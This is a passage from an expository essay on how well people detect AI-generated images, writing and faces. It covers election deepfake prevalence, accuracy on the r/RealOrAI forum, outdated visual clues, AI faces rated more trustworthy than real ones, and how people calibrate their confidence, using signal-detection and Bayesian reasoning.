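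Tesla's lawyers declined to say whether the recordings were authentic for as long as that suited their client. This was not motivated reasoning in the psychological sense, because they never claimed to believe that the recordings were fake. A survey that recorded only their public position would have counted them as doubters.

### How common AI images were in one election

How much suspicion is reasonable depends on how many fakes are circulating. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on the images in 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between April 24 and 29, 2025, the week of the federal election. The software flagged 5.9% of the images, and the rate was highest on X, at 7.9%.

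In a test on posts from the same collection, the software correctly identified 77.9% of the AI images and 99.2% of the real ones. Correcting for both kinds of error puts the true share at about 6.6% and implies that roughly one in eight flagged images was real.

Few of these images were the kind of deepfake people worry about. Livernoche and colleagues counted any AI-generated or AI-edited image, including altered logos, and a second AI model classified about half of the flagged images as harmless or unrelated to politics. Flagged images received 0.5% of views on X, and politically harmful ones 0.1%. Realistic fabricated images were less common but drew more views than most other political kinds.

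If an image has a 0.5% prior chance of being fake, and it looks fake to someone who is right 60% of the time, the chance that it is fake is still less than 1%. If that person is right 95% of the time, the chance is about 9%. A Canadian voter who called images AI whenever they looked a little odd would therefore have been wrong nearly every time.

Who had posted the image also made only a modest difference. Overall, the software flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% from left-leaning ones, but much of this gap arose because left-leaning accounts were mostly on Bluesky, where AI images were rare. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%. Knowing that a poster on X leaned right rather than left raised the odds that an image was AI-generated by a factor of about 1.6, roughly as much as a weak visual impression does.

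These figures don't transfer easily to the Netanyahu or Sudanese disputes. They describe still images in peacetime, and video generators have improved since. A clip that millions of people are arguing about is also more likely to be fake than a random one from a feed, because surprising or damaging material is more likely to be forged. During the Iran war, the AI-generated rubble video was already circulating when Netanyahu gave his press conference, which was a good reason for a higher prior than 0.5%. For Sudan, Mohamed offers no comparable count. The claim that AI fakes were rare there relies on an interview with Beam Reports, whose fact-checkers can only count the fakes they find.

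## Visual clues used on Reddit's r/RealOrAI

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI argue about whether photos, videos and recordings are machine-made, as people did with the Netanyahu clips. But the forum isn't tied to a war or a party, so most members have less reason to want a particular answer. Its rules also make it possible to check who was right. Elmas collected 7,945 posts and 288,277 comments from the forum, and 92% of the posts date from after May 2025, when the forum began using a bot to keep score.

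### How the forum keeps score

Anyone who posts an item must label it "Help" if they don't know whether it is real and want advice, or "Guess" if they know and want to test others. The submitter of a "Guess" post sends the answer privately to a bot, and the rules forbid revealing it in the comments. After 12 hours the bot publishes the answer, along with a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the comments lean towards "AI". Commenters who call an item AI must explain why.

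Elmas treated the published answer as the truth and a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI". Only 285 of the 898 guess posts had both an answer and a score, because many submitters never sent the bot an answer and many posts got too few comments within 12 hours to be scored.

| | Forum said "AI" | Forum said "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 119 AI posts | 95 | 24 |
| 166 real posts | 55 | 111 |

The forum was right about 72.3% of the posts, while someone who always answered "real" would have been right about 58%. Its hit rate was 95/119, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate was 55/166, or 33%. The z values are 0.836 and −0.436, so

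d' = 0.836 + 0.436 = 1.27

c = −0.5 × (0.836 − 0.436) = −0.20

The forum could tell real from AI fairly well (measured by d') but leaned towards answering "AI" (measured by c). Because there were more real posts than AI ones, accuracy would have been highest with a slight lean towards "real", at a c of about 0.26. Leaning towards "AI" lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, but it meant false alarms (real posts judged to be AI) outnumbered misses by more than two to one.

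These rates are for hard cases. People who want to test a forum have good reason to pick a real photograph that looks fake or a fake that looks real, so the forum would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Members also grew more suspicious. The odds that they would call a real post AI rose by about 16% each month (p = 0.007), or roughly fivefold over eleven months. The odds that they would catch an AI post rose at a similar rate (p = 0.056), and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Since hits and false alarms rose together, the most likely explanation is a shift in response bias, with little change in skill. Elmas suggests that members came to expect more AI as it became more common, which would be a reasonable change in their prior. Better generators or a different mix of posts could also have contributed.

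### What commenters point to

To study people's reasons, Elmas searched for comments that gave a verdict followed by a word such as "because" or "since", and used several AI models to sort them. Of the 10,745 comments that remained, 53% argued that the item was AI and 36% that it was real. Most of the others were undecided or blamed ordinary editing. A comment could give more than one reason.

| Reason given | Share of comments | Of these, argued "AI" |
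|---|---|---|
| A visible or audible detail | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| Whether the scene is plausible | 20.7% | 57.2% |
| Whether things stay consistent between frames | 10.4% | 48.3% |
| Knowledge of AI tools and their faults | 8.1% | 37.8% |
| Expertise in the subject shown | 4.4% | 34.9% |
| Where the item came from | 3.9% | 31.7% |

Among comments about visible or audible details, those that mentioned sound most often contained a verdict of "AI" (74%), followed by those that mentioned anatomy, such as hands and faces, or artefacts, such as blurring and warping (66% each). Comments that mentioned lighting or written text contained that verdict about as often as comments in general. Some people argued that garbled lettering proved an image was AI, and others that legible lettering proved it was real.

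The percentages show which verdict people reached with each clue, not how often they were right. The sorting was also rough, as two people who labelled the same 150 comments agreed only modestly on which ones cited artefacts.

Commenters who knew about AI tools, or about something in the picture, such as horses or hospital equipment, mostly argued that the item was real. Elmas thinks they were correcting other members' false alarms. These commenters may not be less suspicious than other members in general, since experts have more reason to comment when everyone else seems to be wrong.

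### One commenter against the whole thread

Individual commenters who gave reasons on guess posts were right 66% of the time. Elmas says that always answering "real" would have done better, at 69%, but the published counts don't support this. Of the 205 posts in this part of the analysis, 130 (63%) were real. The comments also clustered on AI posts. Elmas's other figures imply that these posts received about half of the 594 verdicts, so always answering "real" would have been right only about half the time. Commenters showed some skill, with a d' of roughly 0.9, but this was lower than the 1.27 for the forum's score.

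The same figures imply that individuals caught 78% of the AI posts and called about 45% of the real ones AI. If three people with these rates voted independently, the majority would catch 88% of AI posts but still call 43% of real posts AI. Even with fifteen voters, the majority would call about 35% of real posts AI. Voting cancels out errors that different people make on different items, but it does little to correct a shared tendency to call real posts AI.

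Elmas's small samples fit this. The majority was wrong on 11 of the 20 posts with three reasoned verdicts, and in nine of those cases it called a real post AI. On the 27 posts with four or more, the majority was right 85% of the time. However, posts that attract many explanations may be easier to judge, and forum members read one another's comments, so their votes aren't independent.

### Checking where an item came from

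Few commenters looked for an item's source, for example with a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online. Only 3.9% mentioned a source. More could probably find one, but linking to the original on a guess post would give away the answer and break the rules.

One successful search for an item's source can settle the matter for everyone. In February 2026 the bot began adding a short summary of the arguments to its score, and 20.6% of the 821 summaries mentioned where the item came from. Elmas takes this as a sign that communities pick out the most reliable evidence, but much of the rise from individual comments to summaries could occur simply because a summary covers several comments. If 3.9% of comments mention a source, a thread of six comments has a 21% chance of containing at least one that does. Also, 774 of the summaries came from help posts, where members were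 free to post what they had found.

A reverse image search is much more informative when it finds an original than when it doesn't. Suppose that a search finds a trustworthy original for 40% of real pictures and wrongly seems to find one for 1% of AI pictures. Finding an original then multiplies the odds that the picture is real by 40. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that it is fake by only 1.65 (99% divided by 60%), which is about as informative as a weak visual impression. This may be why people who mentioned a source mostly argued that the item was real. The method works poorly for new pictures, because a genuine photograph taken an hour ago has no earlier copies to find.

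Searching online to check false information can also make it seem more believable to ordinary people, according to work by Aslett and colleagues described in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). The risk may be smaller for pictures, because an image search looks for a picture's first appearance, while a text search can bring up other pages that repeat the false story. Still, someone who searched for the Netanyahu café video could have found Tasnim's article calling it fake. Elmas likewise warns that one confident but false claim about a source could sway a whole thread.

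### Why clues to AI images go out of date

The strength of a visual clue is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often it appears in AI images than in real ones. Suppose that 20% of AI pictures of people show a hand with an extra finger, and that 1% of real photographs seem to because of the angle or the light. Seeing an extra finger then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 20, which raises a prior probability of 20% to 83%. If a better generator makes the mistake in only 1% of its pictures, the ratio falls to 1, and seeing the finger should leave the viewer's estimate at 20%. Someone who learned the clue from the older generator will still say 83%. Viewers made this kind of mistake about the light on Netanyahu's palm.

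Normal hands were never strong evidence that a picture was real. Even with the older generator, 80% of AI pictures had normal hands, compared with 99% of real ones, so seeing normal hands lowered the odds of a fake by only about a fifth.

The largest study of these errors is Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. It covers images from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. These are diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors to a website judged 450 AI images and 149 real photographs, and were right about 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones. The researchers sorted the errors into five types:

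- anatomy, such as merged fingers or an overlong neck
- style, such as waxy skin or a cinematic look
- function, such as slack guitar strings or a strap that melts into a jacket
- physics, such as shadows that point in different directions
- social and cultural details, such as the wrong uniform

People looked for the errors they had heard about. They mentioned anatomy in 61% of their comments and functional errors in 21%. Yet functional errors were the most common type the researchers found in the 218 AI images that people found hardest, appearing in 59% of them, compared with 51% for anatomical errors. The comparison is loose because the comments covered the easier images too. Still, viewers seem to have focused much of their attention on hands when an object in the background would often have been a better clue.

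Whether people could see the errors depended on the picture and on how long they looked. AI portraits with one face and a blurred background were among the most convincing tenth of images more often than posed group photos were (16% against 3%). The website set a random viewing time for each picture, and accuracy on AI images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds. Extra time helped most with functional errors. The pictures that the researchers had chosen for realism were harder to spot than 84% of new pictures made from the same prompts. Someone who spreads a fake on purpose can also choose the most realistic pictures.

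Newer generators have removed much of this evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to judge photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food. The AI versions came from six generators available in late 2025 and early 2026. People detected 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 52.5% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76% for 2024 images, since the earlier pictures showed people and the later ones mostly objects. But the gaps between generators in the same test show that a clue that works on one tool's images can fail on another's.

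Tan and colleagues also found that real photographs contain the flaws people take as signs of AI. Participants called 51% of genuine receipts synthetic, pointing to creases, blurred print and crooked text. One complained that "the receipt is warped, not a clean rectangle", but paper receipts often look like that. Participants detected 71% of the fake receipts, which gives a d' of 0.5 and a c of −0.3, a lean towards "AI". For damaged electronics, d' was similar (0.7), but c was 0.2, a lean towards "real". Participants had no reason to prefer fake receipts to fake phones, so a bias towards one answer can arise without any motive.

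Slower answers were less accurate here, with 72% correct in the fastest fifth and 61% in the slowest. Tan and colleagues let people choose how long to take, and people take longest over pictures they can't decide about. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 experiment, which assigned viewing times at random.

Good training can bring people's clues up to date. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson, which raised their accuracy by nine percentage points, from 72%. Most of the improvement came on real images, where accuracy rose by 14 points, although the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 28. Earlier training on AI faces had made people worse at recognising real ones. The analysts' lesson included real photographs and a warning against relying on any single clue, which may explain the difference. But the lesson and the test both used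 images from 2024 generators, so the experiment didn't test how well the training would work on newer pictures.

### Clues to AI writing

Clues to AI writing have aged in the same way. Before ChatGPT existed, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether online dating, job-hunting and home-rental profiles were written by a person or by AI. People were right 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped much. They correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI. They also took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although profiles with mistakes were more often human. Talk of family made a profile seem human but was equally common in both kinds.

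Jakesch and colleagues then trained software to predict these judgments and used it to select AI profiles that would seem human. People judged 66% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles humans had written. Someone running a generator can exploit a mistaken clue that many people rely on.

By 2025 some readers had found much better clues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge articles, half of them AI-generated. In a first batch of 60, the four who rarely used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and called 52% of the human ones AI, which is close to guessing. The five who often did caught 93% and called only 4% of the human ones AI. Across 300 articles, the majority verdict of these five was wrong on one.

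This crowd did far better than the majorities on r/RealOrAI, partly because its members were individually much better and partly because they noticed different things. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, another found the quotations unnatural, and others looked at sentence structure. But there were only five of them, and Russell and colleagues had looked for recruits who resembled their first successful reader, so the results show what experienced readers can do but not how common such readers are.

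Even these readers could fail when the software changed. One reader, who treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught at least 87% of the articles from earlier models but only 17% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-Pro, which writes more informally. When they also told o1-Pro to avoid known signs of AI writing, the reader caught none. The experts mentioned vocabulary in about a third of their explanations for false alarms, typically because a human author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

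Writers were already abandoning some of those words. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" had become much more common after ChatGPT's release, but they began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI. "Significant", a more ordinary word that also spread with ChatGPT, continued to spread. Geng and Trotta think authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that had become embarrassing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) similarly reports that "underscore" had become the most frequent AI-linked word in full papers, while authors seemed more likely to replace "delve" and "showcase".

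The meaning of a clue can reverse over time, so a rule learned in one year can mislead a reader in another. The expert readers who worked for Russell and colleagues took dashes as a sign of human writing, because AI text mostly avoided them. But when Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, asked students in Vermont how they recognised AI writing, the long dash was one of the few signs on which the students broadly agreed.

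### Stale clues and convenient ones

A person who calls a real photograph AI because of its odd-looking hands may be making an honest mistake. They give odd hands the weight that used to be right, and would do so for any picture. A motivated viewer would treat odd hands as strong evidence in a picture that embarrasses their own side and ignore them in one that embarrasses the other. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to match people's priors, put the same flaw into congenial and uncongenial pictures, and see whether people give it more weight in the uncongenial ones.

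None of the studies of clues described here shows people choosing a clue to fit a verdict they want. Elmas had no information on what members of r/RealOrAI wanted to be true. The closest evidence for video comes from the study of fake Pelosi videos, where viewers complained more about her voice and mouth when her words were out of character, even though the technique was the same throughout. That shows that expectations affect which clues people notice, but not that wishes do.

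For text, the nearest evidence comes from Morgenstern and colleagues, who also analysed 6,046 reasons that Wikipedia editors gave for labelling text as AI-generated. The editors complained of promotional and enthusiastic writing, whereas the students complained of a neutral tone with no opinions. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often call text AI when it doesn't suit its setting, because they expect an encyclopedia to be neutral and a friend to have opinions. Readers may first sense that something is out of place and then look for a feature to name. The study didn't test whether the labels were correct or whether the editors wanted a particular answer, and three editors placed 70% of the labels.

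People also use "AI" as a complaint. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. In some reviews, "AI-generated" seemed to mean little more than shallow or formulaic. In others, several readers of the same book independently cited concrete evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Suspicion was most common for books about generative AI, at 35%, but the sample had only 37 critical reviews of such books. Dibia suggests that reading about AI brings the idea to mind and that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, may keep it there. The reviews can't be used to test this explanation, and books about generative AI may contain more AI writing.

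*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analysed 2,318 judgments and found that readers could not distinguish AI-written news from human writing, and that expertise in the subject predicted accuracy better than political orientation did. But accuracy is a poor measure of motivated reasoning, because a partisan who rejects unwelcome articles as AI-written and accepts welcome ones as human can score the same as someone who guesses.

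## AI faces rated more trustworthy than real ones

People judge whether a face looks trustworthy in as little as a tenth of a second, long before they could check it for odd shadows. On average, they find AI-made faces slightly more trustworthy than real ones, even when the faces are strangers' and they have no reason to want a particular answer.

Nightingale and Farid (2022) reported this finding in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, a study of how well fake profile pictures work. Before the 2020 election, a 17-year-old in the United States had invented a candidate for Congress and given him a Twitter account with a computer-generated portrait, and Twitter verified the account.

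### Three experiments with matched faces

Nightingale and Farid took their synthetic faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator whenever the discriminator detects its pictures, until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them from real photographs.

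For a fair comparison, the real faces had to resemble the synthetic ones closely. In *Synthetic faces*, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) chose 400 StyleGAN2 faces that varied in gender, age and race. Another neural network turned each face into a short set of numbers, designed so that faces that look alike to people get similar numbers. The researchers used these numbers to find the most similar faces in a large collection of real photographs from Flickr. They then picked one match for each synthetic face by hand, avoiding cluttered backgrounds and pictures with other people in them because these could have revealed which faces were real.

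In the first experiment, 315 people each judged 128 faces, half of them real, with no time limit. They were right 48.2% of the time, with a sensitivity (d') of −0.09, which is effectively zero, and they leaned towards neither answer. In the second, 219 other people had a lesson on common flaws in synthetic faces and learned the right answer after each judgment. They were right 59% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.46 for someone who leans towards neither answer. Scientific American reports that participants overwhelmingly identified some of the fakes.

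In the third experiment of Nightingale and Farid's *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (2022), 223 people rated 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. Nightingale told *Scientific American* that the researchers had expected the synthetic faces to score lower.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the synthetic faces were rated 0.34 points more trustworthy than the real ones, a gap of about 6% of the scale's range, or about half a standard deviation. Nightingale and Farid describe the synthetic faces as 7.7% more trustworthy, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. The same answers on a scale from 0 to 6 would have given about 10%. The 0.34-point gap was smaller than the one between women's and men's faces, which averaged 4.94 and 4.36.

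The gap was small but consistent across people. The published test statistic implies that roughly five in six raters rated the synthetic faces higher on average, assuming the differences between raters followed a bell curve.

### Less realistic and more trusted

McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues repeated the comparison in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (2026). They reused the earlier real and StyleGAN2 faces and added 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which is a newer type of generator. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people judged whether 96 faces were real or synthetic and were right 58.4% of the time. Participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 ones. A separate group rated how trustworthy the faces looked.

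| Faces | Average trust rating (1 to 7) | Difference from real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.03 | |
| StyleGAN2 | 4.36 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion (Adobe Firefly) | 4.70 | 0.67 |

The 0.33 gap for StyleGAN2 nearly matches the 0.34 found earlier. This shows that the result holds for new raters, but it is weak evidence about other faces because both experiments used the same pictures. All the ratings were lower this time. The StyleGAN2 faces scored 4.36, below the 4.48 that real faces received in the first experiment, so ratings are only comparable within one experiment.

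The diffusion faces looked less real than the StyleGAN2 faces but got higher trust ratings, so something other than apparent realism must raise trust in them. McGuire suggests that two different psychological mechanisms may produce judgments of realism and trustworthiness.

This comparison uses averages for whole sets of faces, based on judgments by different groups of people. Within each set, the more realistic faces could still be trusted more.

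Believing that a face is real can also affect other kinds of trust. In *On the realness of people who do not exist*, Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to conform to faces they had judged to be real. People also judged faces from generative adversarial networks to be real more often than actual photographs. Telling participants that some faces were artificial lowered trust, much as warnings about deepfakes make people doubt genuine videos. PetaPixel's *Research Finds AI Deepfaked Faces Look More Real Than Genuine Photos* (2023) adds that people considered the less attractive faces more real.

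### Are AI faces more average?

Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces resemble the average face, which people tend to trust more. The idea draws on face-space theory, in which the brain represents each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. Typical faces cluster around a prototype at the centre, and distinctive ones lie further out. Typical faces feel more familiar, which may make them seem trustworthy.

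The way StyleGAN2 generates faces is a reason to expect typical ones. It builds each face from a set of random numbers, and unusual numbers tend to produce flawed pictures. A common adjustment, the truncation trick, pulls the numbers towards their average, which improves the pictures but makes them less varied.

Ivory and Nightingale, in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (2026), tested the explanation on the 1,200 faces that McGuire and colleagues had used. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points along the lips and eyelids. After aligning the faces and scaling them to the same distance between the eyes, the researchers averaged the real ones to make eight prototypes, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They then calculated

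averageness = −√(sum of squared distances between the face's landmarks and the prototype's)

A face identical to its prototype would score 0, and more distinctive faces score lower. Real faces averaged −0.053, StyleGAN2 faces −0.046 and diffusion faces −0.047. Both synthetic sets were about half a standard deviation more average than the real faces and did not differ significantly from each other.

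The premise is correct, at least for the shape of the face. Ivory and Nightingale then tested whether more average faces fooled more people. They found no significant link between averageness and accuracy in any of 24 groups of 50 faces (three sources, two genders and four racial groups).

That may understate the effect, since each group was small. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, accuracy fell as averageness rose, as the theory predicts. If the groups were independent and averageness had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But accuracy fell by only about three percentage points per standard deviation of averageness. Since StyleGAN2 faces are half a standard deviation more average than real ones, averageness would let one or two more of every hundred StyleGAN2 faces pass as real.

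Averageness was more closely related to trust. Trust rose significantly with averageness in 10 of the 24 groups, fell in one (real East Asian men) and showed no reliable trend in 13. The link was strongest for StyleGAN2 faces, especially those of white women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points per standard deviation of averageness. It was absent for synthetic East Asian faces.

By a rough estimate from the published trends, averageness explains about a quarter of StyleGAN2's 0.33-point trust advantage. Across all 24 groups, trust rose by an average of about 0.18 points per standard deviation of averageness, so half a standard deviation accounts for about 0.09 points. Even the steeper average trend among StyleGAN2 faces (0.29) gives only 0.15 points. Averageness explains a smaller share of the 0.67-point gap for diffusion faces, and it can't explain why people trusted them more than StyleGAN2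 faces, because the two sets were equally average.

Ivory and Nightingale measured only the positions of facial landmarks, so their scores leave out skin, hair, clothing and background, and a face might look typical in ways the scores miss. Dunn, White and colleagues found in *Too good to be true* (2026) that 36 super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces, were better than ordinary participants at telling AI faces from real ones. According to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, super-recognisers tended to classify a face as artificial when it looked too average and symmetrical. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that perceived averageness may differ from measured averageness, or that super-recognisers use some other clue and mistake it for averageness.

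### Smiles, photographs and generators

Smiling doesn't explain the result either. People rate smiling faces as more trustworthy, which should have helped the real faces, since 65.5% of them were smiling compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones, according to a passage from the 2022 paper quoted by ZME Science (2022). However, a count of smiles doesn't measure how warm each smile looked, and Ivory and Nightingale note that their own model left out happiness.

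Photo quality is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The real faces came from Flickr, where people post snapshots taken in all kinds of light. Ivory and Nightingale added brightness, head angle and a measure of edges in the image to their model of trust, and none significantly improved it. But these measures are crude and would miss much of what separates a flattering portrait from an ordinary photo.

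This matters most for the diffusion faces, because Adobe trained Firefly on its own library of stock photographs and on openly licensed images. Stock photographers often choose and light their subjects to look appealing. If Firefly learned that style, part of the 0.67-point gap could come from the difference between stock portraits and snapshots. Comparing Firefly's faces with real stock portraits would test this, but McGuire and colleagues compared them only with Flickr photographs.

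The choice of synthetic faces also favours AI, because the researchers screened out pictures with obvious flaws, as somebody making a fake profile would probably do. White StyleGAN2 faces may be a special case, since Miller et al. found that people took them for human more often than real white faces. Ivory and Nightingale also cite a 2017 study in which people trusted faces from earlier software less than real ones.

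The evidence supports a modest preference for carefully selected faces from two generators over Flickr photographs, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that each new generator will produce more trustworthy faces than the last.

### Faces made with ChatGPT

Firefly's faces looked less real than StyleGAN2's, but that isn't true of diffusion models in general. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* used ChatGPT with the diffusion model DALL·E. The researchers gave ChatGPT a real photograph and asked for an image of a fictional person with the same gender and ethnicity and a similar background and lighting, which gave them more control than StyleGAN2 allows.

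ChatGPT's pictures were consistently good, while the photographs varied in lighting and blur, so the researchers adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness of each synthetic picture to match its real counterpart. Even then, people did worse than chance because they called the synthetic faces real more often than they did the photographs.

A second experiment used 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. Viewers know what these people look like, which should make fakes easier to spot. The 115 participants still judged 68% of the synthetic images and 70% of the photographs to be real. Their d' was 0.10, not reliably different from zero.

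Knowing the celebrity mostly made people more likely to answer "real", which helped them recognise genuine photographs but made them slightly worse at catching fakes. According to the researchers' statistical model, people who didn't know a celebrity's face at all called 59% of the photographs and 66% of the synthetic images real, compared with 79% and 71% for people who knew the face extremely well. The researchers suggest that people accept a lot of variation in a face they know well, so a small deviation doesn't make them suspicious.

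Reference photographs helped more. When the researchers placed the picture between two others labelled as real photographs of the same person, participants caught 56% of the synthetic images instead of 32%, and d' rose to 0.46. Without the labels, when any one of the three pictures might have been synthetic, participants found the synthetic one only about a third of the time. Both versions showed the same pictures, so much of the help came from knowing that the other two were genuine.

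The ChatGPT experiments show that AI faces can look more real than photographs even after careful matching for quality, while the Firefly results show that AI faces can be rated more trustworthy without looking more real. None of the ChatGPT experiments measured trust, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT's faces have both advantages.

### AI-written answers from a debate programme

People can also prefer an AI's version of what someone says. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which panellists answer audience questions. About half the panellists were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people and doctors. For each of 520 real answers, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote another version in the panellist's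 name. The model received only the question, the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia page and an instruction to answer conversationally in about 200 words.

In June 2024, 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that AI had written any of them. An answer counted as "authentic" if the named person was likely to have given it in a debate, so participants were judging whether it fit the speaker rather than looking for signs of a machine.

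People rated the AI answers as more authentic than the real ones. Herbold and colleagues measured this preference with a rank correlation, where 0 means neither kind was rated higher and 1 means the AI version always was. The correlation was 0.55 when people saw one answer at a time, 0.28 when they compared the two versions side by side, and 0.25 when they read one answer with a short biography of the speaker. The AI's advantage in relevance and coherence was much larger, at about 0.8 or more.

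Participants showed some discernment, rating a real answer as less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attributed it to a randomly chosen panellist. Yet they judged about half of the AI answers to differ in content from the originals. The researchers examined 50 of those pairs and found that the AI had taken a different position from the panellist in 13. Over the whole set, that implies that about one AI answer in eight gave the speaker a view they hadn't expressed.

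The AI had some advantages. The panellists were speaking live, under pressure, and sometimes avoided the question. In 14 of the 50 pairs only the AI answered the question, while in two only the panellist did. The AI also wrote from a summary of the person's career and party, so its answers may have been closer to the public's idea of the speaker than the real answers were. A viewer who relies on the rule "he would never say that" could then find the fake more believable than the original. Herbold and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would be the verbal equivalent of a face that is closer to the average.

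Two people rating the same answer agreed only modestly. People who suspected AI might also have judged differently, and a few participants said afterwards that very coherent answers had made them suspicious.

Preferring fluent, relevant answers is often sensible, though the preference also affects how people grade chatbots. It is a poor guide to whether a person really said something, because real people hesitate, digress and dodge questions.

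### A preference without a motive

The face result reflects a perceptual preference, not motivated reasoning. The people rating StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces saw silent strangers with no party affiliation, so they had no reason to care whether a face was trustworthy. The debate answers did concern politics, but Herbold and colleagues' main comparisons pool participants of all political preferences, so they don't measure partisan motive.

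Trust in AI faces can still combine with motivated reasoning when a face comes with a message. Suppose a viewer finds an account campaigning for a cause and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is fake. The account posts at all hours of the night, which is three times as likely for a fake account as for a real one, so the odds of a fake should triple. Its portrait is a trustworthy-looking AI face. Since AI faces look slightly more trustworthy than real ones, the portrait should leave the odds about the same. A viewer who finds it reassuring might instead multiply them by 0.7. If the viewer also likes the cause, they might halve the weight of the night-time posting and multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. Together, these errors would leave the viewer thinking there is about a 21% chance that the account is fake, when the evidence supports about 43%.

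| Viewer | Weight given to the odd detail | Weight given to the face | Judged chance that the account is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 3 | 1 | 43% |
| Reassured by the face | 3 | 0.7 | 34% |
| Likes the cause | 1.5 | 1 | 27% |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.7 | 21% |

For a viewer with both biases, the odd detail and the pleasant face cancel out almost exactly, leaving the estimate where it started.

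When viewers dislike the message, the two biases have opposite effects. An opponent of the cause who treats the odd detail as six times as likely on a fake would put the chance that the account is fake at 60%, but the pleasant face would lower that to 51%. An appealing portrait can therefore help a fake account with people on both sides, while motivated reasoning helps it only with those who agree with it.

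These weights are invented, and none of the face experiments attached a political message to a face. But some evidence suggests that impressions of a face affect whether people judge it to be real. In *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated* (Dolan, 2025), every photograph showed a real person, yet most participants called many of the faces fake. How attractive and trustworthy they found a face strongly influenced their answers.

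## How confident people are, and how often they are right

People who give a clue too much weight become too sure of their verdict, and someone who is sure has little reason to check where a clip came from. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the usual standard, which is that a person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments should be right about 70% of the time.

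People can be overconfident by overestimating how many answers they got right, or by being more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 20 clips as real or fake, and each is 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of the other ten.

| | Right when 90% sure | Right when 60% sure | Total right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 65% | 75% |
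| Ben | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 65% | 75% |

Ana and Ben both overestimate their accuracy by ten percentage points. Ana's confidence is still useful, because she is right more often when she is more confident. Ben's is misleading, because he averages 81% confidence on his wrong answers and 72% on his right ones, so his less confident answers deserve more trust.

### An early test with deepfake videos

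Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, showed 16 ten-second videos of unknown actors to 210 people and told them half were deepfakes. They avoided political content so that viewers would have no motive to prefer one answer. One group could win £3 if their answer on a randomly chosen video was right, another read a warning about the harm deepfakes can do, and the third group got neither.

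All three groups averaged about nine right answers out of 16. Overall accuracy was 57.6% (sensitivity d' = 0.48). People called 67% of the videos authentic even though they knew that only half were (response bias c = 0.52 towards "real"). Money and warnings didn't change this. Most people in every group said they were highly motivated, so there was little room for either to help.

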